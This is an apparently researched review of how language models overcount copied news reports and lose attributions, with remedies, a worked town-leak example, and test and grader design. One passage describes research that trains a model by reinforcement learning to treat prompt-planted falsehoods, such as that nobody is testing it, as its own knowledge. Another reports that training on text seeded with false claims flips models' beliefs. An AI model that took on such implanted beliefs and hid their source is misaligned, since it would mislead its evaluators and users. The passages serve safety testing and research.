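Ranking passages by the credibility of their source made every model worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a trustworthy outlet may have nothing relevant to the question, so its passages can push out better ones. Filtering out low-credibility outlets barely helped, and it can remove the misleading article that a model needs to see to recognize a rebuttal. Keeping all the passages and describing their sources worked best.

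The gains are small, though. A system that answered "no" to every question would have been right 79.5 percent of the time, and most of these systems scored below that. Asking Llama 3.1 to reason before answering, without ratings, raised its score by 6 points, but the same request lowered Qwen-2's by about 6. The descriptions barely helped people either. Four researchers who judged a sample of the claims were right 49.5 percent of the time without the descriptions and 50.3 percent with them.

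Several systems are designed to handle conflicting evidence. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) sorts conflicts by whether a fact has changed over time, someone has skewed the evidence, or the cause is unclear. *ArbGraph* (2026) repeatedly adjusts the credibility scores of contradictory claims and passes on those that score well. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) converts unresolved disagreement into a measure of uncertainty, and *ERA* (2026) describes a system that withholds an answer when the evidence is uncertain or conflicting.

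Such methods could retain the inspector's finding alongside the residents' belief. But ten reprints all agree, so checking for conflict gives no reason to examine them. Withholding an answer also doesn't help the water manager, who must decide tonight whether to close the intake.

### Training a model not to respond to copies

Schuster and colleagues went on to train the bias out of a model, using two versions of it. The teacher is the original, which stays fixed. The student is the same model with a small number of extra parameters that training can adjust. Both see prompts in which two sources disagree. In the plain prompt, U, each source's table appears once. In the repeated prompt, R, one of the tables appears again. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

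loss = λ × D(teacher on U, student on U) + (1 − λ) × D(teacher on U, student on R)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term penalizes the student for departing from the teacher when nothing is repeated, which helps preserve the model's existing preferences among sources. The second term compares the student's answer to the prompt with the repetition against the teacher's answer to the prompt without it. It is small only when the student responds as though the extra copy were not there.

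Suppose the teacher gives the registry's date 70 percent and the other date 30 percent. If the extra copy drags the student down to 20 percent for the registry's date, the divergence is about 0.58. At 60 percent it is about 0.02. The researchers set λ to 0.2, so ignoring the copy counts four times as much as preserving the old behavior. (An appendix gives λ as 200, which would make the second weight negative and is presumably a slip.)

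Researchers trained Gemma-3-4B on 1,500 examples whose sources were newspapers and named individuals, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They then tested it on government offices and social media accounts, which were not in the training examples. When a government table conflicted with a repeated table that had no source, training reduced the shift caused by repetition from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government table. When the repeated table came from social media, the shift fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

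These results come from fine-tuning and the credibility instruction together, on one small model. They don't show how much the training would achieve alone.

A more serious doubt is that training may teach the student model to discount real confirmation. It learns to answer as if the second table were absent, and none of its training examples included a second table based on separate work. At Harnwick, such a model might treat the plant worker and the chemistry teacher as merely repeating the angler. After training, the model's responses to two accounts with a table each were much closer to its responses to two accounts sharing one table. This change improves its judgment when the accounts copied each other but worsens it when they didn't.

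### Training on labeled sources

Hwang and colleagues describe an earlier method, from 2024, in which Pan and others labeled each retrieved document in the prompt as high or low in credibility, based on its source's reputation. Pan's team also trained models to take these labels into account when writing. Hwang and colleagues object that many sources have no established reputation, and that a source with a good reputation may not have a good record.

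A model can also learn which tags mark useful texts without being told. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, attached random strings to training texts as tags, with one tag marking the useful texts. In later training, models made more use of new texts that carried that tag. Developers could use an outlet's name or an agency credit as the tag. It would have to be hard to forge, because anyone who learned which tag marks useful texts could add it to a false story.

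Training data can also do harm. Metales and colleagues report that Churina and others, in a 2025 study, continued training Qwen 2.5 models on text with growing shares of false claims, and that the number of beliefs that flipped rose sharply with the share. Repetition made little difference in Metales and colleagues' own experiment, where a learner trained on every copy absorbed 86 percent of the lies about invented people and one trained on each claim only once absorbed 83 percent. The two studies used different training methods, so this doesn't prove that repetition is harmless. It does suggest that a filter should remove every copy of a lie, since reducing eleven copies to one may change very little.

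Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, seems well suited to teaching the model to weigh conflicting sources. Little published work from 2026 appears to use it for this, though AI companies may be doing so privately.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used reinforcement learning for nearly the opposite purpose. They wanted safety tests in which a model holds a false belief, for example that nobody is testing it. They trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. In a further stage, the model received a reward of 1 if it acted on a false statement without naming the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise.

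Sutradhar and Roger deliberately produced attribution loss by training a model on documents about 10,000 invented facts. Before the training, when the model went along with a supplied falsehood, it almost always said where the statement had come from. After the training, and before any reinforcement learning, it treated new falsehoods as its own knowledge in 86 percent of answers to simple questions, up from 9 percent.

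A copy filter can't repair that error, because a model can drop "residents believe" even when it has only one article. But if training can teach a model to drop attributions, reversing the reward might teach it to keep them. The model would receive 1 for keeping "residents believe" and 0 for stating the leak as fact. Sutradhar and Roger warn that rewarding a model on the measure used to evaluate it makes that measure harder to trust, and that would apply here too. The model might learn to put "according to" before every claim, even well-established facts such as the date of the moon landing.

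### Who decides which sources are credible

All of these remedies except copy filtering depend on somebody's view of which sources deserve trust. Schuster and colleagues' training preserves whatever ranking the teacher already had, usually with governments first and individuals last. They decline to recommend any ranking. They think institutions generally deserve trust, but that lobbyists can capture them and that people with little power are sometimes more credible than the official account. A ranking also has to depend on the subject. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found an individual, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

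Rating services can miss misleading sources. The people who labeled articles for Ge and colleagues rated 95.8 percent of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral. Media Bias/Fact Check flagged 30 percent of the misleading sources as unreliable, and the labelers considered 69.8 percent of those flagged sources trustworthy. The labelers may have been too generous, but the service also left the other 70 percent unflagged, and an outlet with a decent rating can publish a bad article.

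Estimating reliability by cross-checking means that no person has to choose which sources to trust, but it favors whichever sources are in the majority. Suppose five papers cover Harnwick. Three reprint one agency, and two do their own reporting and are always right. The agency gets four test questions in ten wrong. On those four, the three reprinting papers outvote the other two, and the system records the agency's answer as correct. It therefore scores the three papers at 1.0 and the two that did their own reporting at 0.6. The weights become 5 × 1.0 − 1 = 4 and 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2, so the agency's answer wins the next disputed vote by 12 to 4, and the scores never recover.

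Grouping the copies first would prevent this, because the agency would then have one vote against two. It would not help if the three papers were independently wrong for the same reason.

A rule requiring two sources will also reject a true report that has only one. If the plant worker is the only person who saw the tank overflow, the rule will reject her account until someone else comes forward, and perhaps nobody can. Metales and colleagues measured this by varying how many of their true claims had a single source.

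| True claims with only one source | True claims accepted by a rule requiring two groups |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 22% |

Filtering the reports so that phi4 judged only one per group avoided most of this loss. Compared with seeing every report, phi4 accepted 1.0 point fewer true claims when 20 percent of them had one source and 2.6 points fewer when 80 percent did. The filter removed copies, but phi4 could still accept a claim supported by a single report.

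Likewise, a low rating can reduce a report's weight, but the system should keep the report and the reason for its rating where a user can find them. The worker's account alone is far from proof, but it would be enough to justify closing the intake.

### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody can rank these remedies from the published numbers, because the studies used different models and measured different things. Schuster and colleagues measured shifts in the probability of an answer, Metales and colleagues counted the lies that models accepted, and Ge and colleagues scored accuracy on claims that were mostly false. A fair comparison would test the same models on the same reports with no remedy, with each remedy alone, and with the most promising pairs of remedies.

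It would also have to detect remedies that work by making a model doubt everything. The Harnwick reports, which state likelihood ratios, show what that requires.

| What the model reads | Correct probability of a leak | What an error would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The angler's story | 25% | A lower answer discounts lone witnesses. |
| The story and two reprints | 25% | A higher answer still counts copies. |
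| The story and two rewrites by a language model | 25% | A higher answer recognizes only identical text. |
| The angler, the plant worker and the chemistry teacher | 75% | A lower answer mistakes confirmation for repetition. |
| Those three and the inspector | 37.5% | A higher answer neglects the dissenting source. |

Schuster and colleagues' fine-tuned model might do well on the reprints but fail on the three separate witnesses. Metales and colleagues' filter should handle both, but it depends on a judge that assesses a single report sensibly, which Gemini 2.5 Flash did not do.

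The best remedy probably depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 combined dependent reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated how they were related, so it may need little more than a list of where each article came from. Phi4 accepted 88 percent of false claims even when a table gave the same wire story as the origin of all three reports. For a model like that, the developer has to filter out the copies. Filtering is also more practical than training for a company that rents a closed model, because the company can always choose what to put in the prompt but may be unable to retrain the model.

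## How to test whether a system keeps belief and evidence apart

The Harnwick items for comparing remedies only require the system to give a probability. A system could get them all right and still write "the plant leaked" in its summary. To catch both errors, testers have to ask the system how probable a leak is and who vouches for it, and they have to change one feature of the articles at a time.

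### Four things to vary

The four features are whether the plant really leaked, whether an article's author asserts the leak or attributes the claim to someone else, how many articles there are, and whether they are copies or independent. Copying requires at least two articles, so the last two features give three arrangements: one article, three copies, and three independent articles. Each arrangement can assert or attribute the claim, and the leak can be real or not, which makes 12 kinds of item.

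The system first reads that a leak has a starting probability of 10 percent, that each witness's account is three times as likely if the plant leaked as if it didn't, and that the papers quote people accurately. It then reads the articles and answers both questions.

| What the articles contain | Who vouches for the leak? | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter who smelled solvent writes, "The plant leaked." | The reporter | 25% |
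| That article and two reprints | The reporter | 25% |
| Three reporters with separate evidence each write, "The plant leaked." | All three reporters | 75% |
| A reporter writes, "An angler says the plant leaked." | The angler | 25% |
| That article and two reprints | The angler | 25% |
| Three reporters separately quote the angler, the plant worker and the chemistry teacher | The angler, the worker and the teacher | 75% |

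The asserted and attributed versions have the same probabilities because their evidence is equally strong. A system that gives the first item 40 percent and the fourth 25 percent is responding to the difference in grammar.

The table has six rows rather than 12 because the system reads the same text, and should give the same answers, whether or not the plant leaked. The truth matters when the tester checks many answers together, because a quarter of the claims with a correct probability of 25 percent should be true. If the tester made half the claims true in every row, the reports would carry no information about which claims are true, and the stated probabilities would be wrong. Shao and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by including rare patterns of reports more often than they naturally occur, then weighting the results to match the natural frequencies.

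The fifth item is the most useful for diagnosis, because it gives a system the chance to make either error or both.

| Who vouches for the leak? | Probability | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The angler | 25% | No error |
| The reporter | 25% | Attribution loss |
| The angler | 75% | Overcounting |
| All three newspapers | 75% | Both errors |
| The angler | 10% | The system ignored the report |

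The tester should put the two questions in separate conversations, since models asked about a belief often check the fact instead. Nguyen and Salim also suggest placing unrelated text between a statement and the question about it, which would make the task more like reading a real article. The tester also needs to ask for a one-sentence summary, because a system that names the angler when asked may still leave him out of a summary.

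### Scores for invariance and sensitivity

Invariance means that the probability stays put when the tester adds copies, and sensitivity means that it moves when the tester adds independent evidence. Both are easiest to measure with L, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying likelihood ratios then becomes adding. Two more independent witnesses should multiply the odds by 9, which raises L by ln 9, or about 2.2. The scores are:

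invariance = 1 − |L(three copies) − L(one report)| / ln 9

sensitivity = [L(three independent reports) − L(one report)] / ln 9

A system that weighs the reports correctly scores 1 on both.

| What the system does | One report | Three copies | Three independent | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the reports correctly | 25% | 25% | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| Counts every article | 25% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 1 |
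| Rejects every report | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Believes every report | 99% | 99% | 99% | 1 | 0 |
| Finds reprints suspicious | 25% | 10% | 75% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Trusts the first report too much | 60% | 60% | 93% | 1 | 1 |

The system that rejects every report keeps its estimate at 10 percent. Copies don't change the estimate, so the system scores 1 for invariance. Three independent witnesses should raise the estimate to 75 percent, but they don't change it either, so the system scores 0 for sensitivity. Its average score would be 0.5, the same as for a system that counts every article. Reporting both scores, or only the lower one, is better than averaging them.

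The last row shows why the test also needs a measure of accuracy. Both scores depend on how far the answer moves, and this system's answer moves by the right amount from the wrong starting point. The average squared distance from the correct probability would reveal the error. The tester also has to cap extreme answers, because the log odds are infinite at 0 and 100 percent. Shao and colleagues used limits of 0.1 and 99.9 percent.

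In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how a system's beliefs change in response to both relayed copies of an observation and new evidence. Their matched transcripts come in four versions: the observation alone, the observation with relayed copies, the observation with new evidence, and the observation with relayed copies followed by new evidence. The fourth version can catch a system that ignores the copies but then responds too weakly to the new evidence.

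Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, were each trained in two ways. After ordinary training on correct probabilities, eight relays shifted the answers by about 1 on the log-odds scale, enough to take a probability from 50 to 73 percent. The second method also penalized a model for changing its answer after relays, or for changing it by the wrong amount after new evidence. It cut the shift caused by relays to about 0.1 and reduced errors in responding to new evidence by 41 to 44 percent.

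A model could achieve the first of those gains by never changing its answer. To rule that out, the researchers compared reports with the same author and the same outcome, one a relay and the other a new observation. They measured how closely the difference in the model's responses tracked the correct difference, on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 means no distinction. Qwen scored 0.03 and Phi 0.07 after ordinary training, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 after the second method. The prompts stated which reports were relays, so the models did not have to work that out.

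An invariance score is fair only if the added reports are copies. Shao and colleagues told models to count each source once, although each source had made three reports. When those reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, a typical error of about 21 percentage points. A test that rewarded following the instruction would have given both models a perfect score. For Claude Haiku 5.5, which tends to overcount, the same instruction raised the squared error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and lowered it by the same amount when they were completely dependent.

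### Choosing the claims, answers and prompts

A model can't answer questions about invented claims from memory, and the tester knows whether the claims are true. Real claims are closer to what users ask about, but a model's existing knowledge interferes with the test. Metales and colleagues included true updates to facts that the models had learned differently. Phi4 accepted 5 percent of these updates with no report and 28 percent with three differently worded reports. Its rates for false versions of known facts were almost the same, at 7 and 25 percent. A low acceptance rate on real claims may therefore show that a model sticks to what it has learned, rather than that it weighs sources carefully. Real claims also stop being useful as tests once fact-checks of them appear online.

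In either case, the false claims should be ones the model might have guessed. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopted a source's errors more often when those errors matched wrong answers they already found plausible, so a test with arbitrary falsehoods would make a system look safer than it is.

Forcing a choice between true and false gives every model the same task, but it can hide the effect of copies, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An "unsure" option reveals more, but a system that always chooses it has perfect invariance. Models also differ greatly in how readily they use it. When Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" for two conflicting tables with no sources, Qwen2.5 32B gave that option an average probability of 59 percent, and OLMo-2 7B gave it 0.2 percent. Asking for a probability avoids the problem if the model can express one sensibly.

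A tester can also read the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next token. These show small shifts that a written answer would hide, and they don't vary from one run to the next. However, the model can't reason before answering, the probabilities aren't available for many closed models, and Huang and colleagues caution that comparing two tokens doesn't give the probability of what the model would write freely. Testing written answers measures what users see, but the answers can be cut off. In Metales and colleagues' experiment, 35 of phi4's answers ran past the length limit, all with five or ten reports in the prompt. The scoring counted them as not accepting the claim, so some of phi4's apparent skepticism toward long runs of copies may be unfinished reasoning.

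Short prompts allow exact answers because the tester controls every report. But they leave out the retrieval step, where an attribution can get separated from its claim. A live search includes that step, but the results change daily and nobody knows the true origin of every page. A reasonable compromise is a fixed collection of pages behind a private search tool. Some pages should carry a false agency credit, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that even an unconfirmed claim of origin changes how much weight models give to evidence.

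### When the grader mistakes a report for a claim

Another language model often grades whether an answer states the leak as fact or reports it as someone's claim. A grader that only looks for false statements can fault a system for quoting somebody else's mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes how this produced a false finding in the author's own research.

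Three agents planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city, the advisor had weather for the wrong month, and the planner's notes covered only part of the trip. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each agent's output went to the other two. A judging model checked the outputs against six facts and flagged any conflicts. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, sharing outputs nearly doubled the share of facts flagged, and Rodrigues concluded that errors were spreading between agents.

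But a planner that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has not adopted the error. In October 2026, Rodrigues had three models from three companies relabel the 1,832 saved outputs from 15 conditions. For each fact, the models labeled whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed a wrong value to another source, gave the correct value or didn't address the fact. A label counted if at least two models agreed.

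| Share of facts, Haiku travel task | No messages | All outputs shared | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge: flagged as false | 28.9% | 55.4% | +26.5 |
| New judges: asserted a wrong value | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 |
| New judges: only attributed a wrong value | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 |
| New judges: either of these | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 |

The new judges found nearly the same increase as the old judge when Rodrigues added the two kinds of label together, so they weren't just more lenient. The increase came entirely from attributed values. When outputs were shared, 49 of the 50 outputs by the planner and advisor attributed the wrong city to another source, one gave the correct city, and none asserted the wrong one. The small fall in asserted errors could be due to chance.

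Rodrigues withdrew the claim about spreading errors, which had appeared in a June 2026 preprint. The preprint's outputs no longer exist, so the new scores come from a later, unpublished version of the study.

The re-score's main weakness is that no human has checked the labels. The three models agreed with each other, but they could all have misread the outputs in the same way. They detected wrong values that an agent had been instructed to state, but they might still miss a teammate adopting one. The shared condition had only 10 trials, all the outputs came from 13 hand-written scenarios, and the agents were told to point out discrepancies. Later trials without that instruction still had more attributed errors when the agents shared outputs.

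Further runs in November gave mixed results. With 40 new trials per condition and two Claude models as judges, sharing lowered asserted errors by 5.1 points when both judges had to flag an error for it to count, but raised them by 1.6 points when only one had to. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agents, asserted errors fell from 15.6 to 1.8 percent by one judge's count, while all mentions of wrong values rose from 34.5 to 57.3 percent. A developer using the original kind of judge would have preferred the agents that never discussed their disagreements.

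The same mistake would spoil the Harnwick test. A grader told that the plant had not leaked might mark "An angler says it leaked" as false, which would reward a system for leaving out the angler's claim. The grader needs Rodrigues's four labels, and people should check a sample of its decisions, including some on answers that drop an attribution and some on answers that keep it.

### Whether faithfulness measures notice a dropped "according to"

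Developers rarely label summaries this way. Most use general measures of quality, which *Preserving What Matters* (2026) sorts into several families. The oldest, such as ROUGE, count words shared with a reference summary. Suppose the reference is "Residents believe the plant leaked on Monday." A simple version of the score is:

score = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

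The measure gives a higher score to the sentence that loses the attribution. "The plant leaked on Monday" scores 2 × 5 / 12, or 0.83, while "People in town think solvent escaped from the plant on Monday", which keeps the attribution, scores 2 × 4 / 18, or 0.44.

Some newer measures check whether the source text implies each sentence of the summary, so in principle they should catch the error. But many of them rely on models like BERT, and BERT tended to treat "said that p" as implying p. Other measures generate questions from the source and check whether the summary answers them. The answer to "When did the plant leak?" is "Monday" with or without the attribution, so only a question such as "Who says it leaked?" would show that the attribution is missing.

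A language model judge can check for attribution if its instructions mention it. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes an 11-item checklist for conversation summaries, and one item is whether the summary attributes every statement and opinion to the participant who made it. A single overall grade is less promising, because *Preserving What Matters* found that such judges' scores cluster together, and one missing phrase in a long summary would hardly change them.

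Nobody appears to have measured directly how often these methods detect a dropped "according to." With little effort, a researcher could take accurate summaries, delete the attributions from one set and reword them in another, changing "according to residents" to "residents say." A suitable measure would lower the first set's scores and leave the second set's unchanged.

The closest published test, *Possible or Definite?* (2026), checks whether rewritten medical notes preserve the uncertainty of a diagnosis. When summarizing for other clinicians, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 43 percent on preserving uncertainty, and 63 percent with a more guarded prompt. It kept only 55 percent of the tested items in summaries and 33 percent when revising the text for patients. A test of attribution loss also has to count omissions separately, or a system could improve its score by never mentioning the residents'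 claim.

### What existing tests cover

Published tests cover each of the four features, but in different places.

| Feature | Tests that vary or label it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is true | KaBLE; Metales and colleagues | Whether an answer keeps an article's attribution |
| Asserted or attributed | FactBank; Rodrigues | How probable the claim is |
| Number of reports | GroupQA; Schuster and colleagues | Confirmation from reporting known to be separate |
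| Copies or independent | Shao and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Articles whose origin the reader must work out |

Two other tests from August 2026 cover related problems. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) uses invented facts about invented colleagues to test whether a system preserves a source's degree of certainty when it compresses its memory. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) measures the effect of redundancy by repeating evidence for an answer that never changes, with no rival claim.

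As of early December 2026, no published test appears to vary all four features together, or to score both attribution loss and overcounting in the same answer.

Human work is the expensive part of these tests, because someone has to trace each real article to its source and check the grader's labels by hand. Computing costs are small. Shao and colleagues collected 57,600 answers from closed models for $99.45, and running the three judges in Rodrigues's October re-score cost $2.71.
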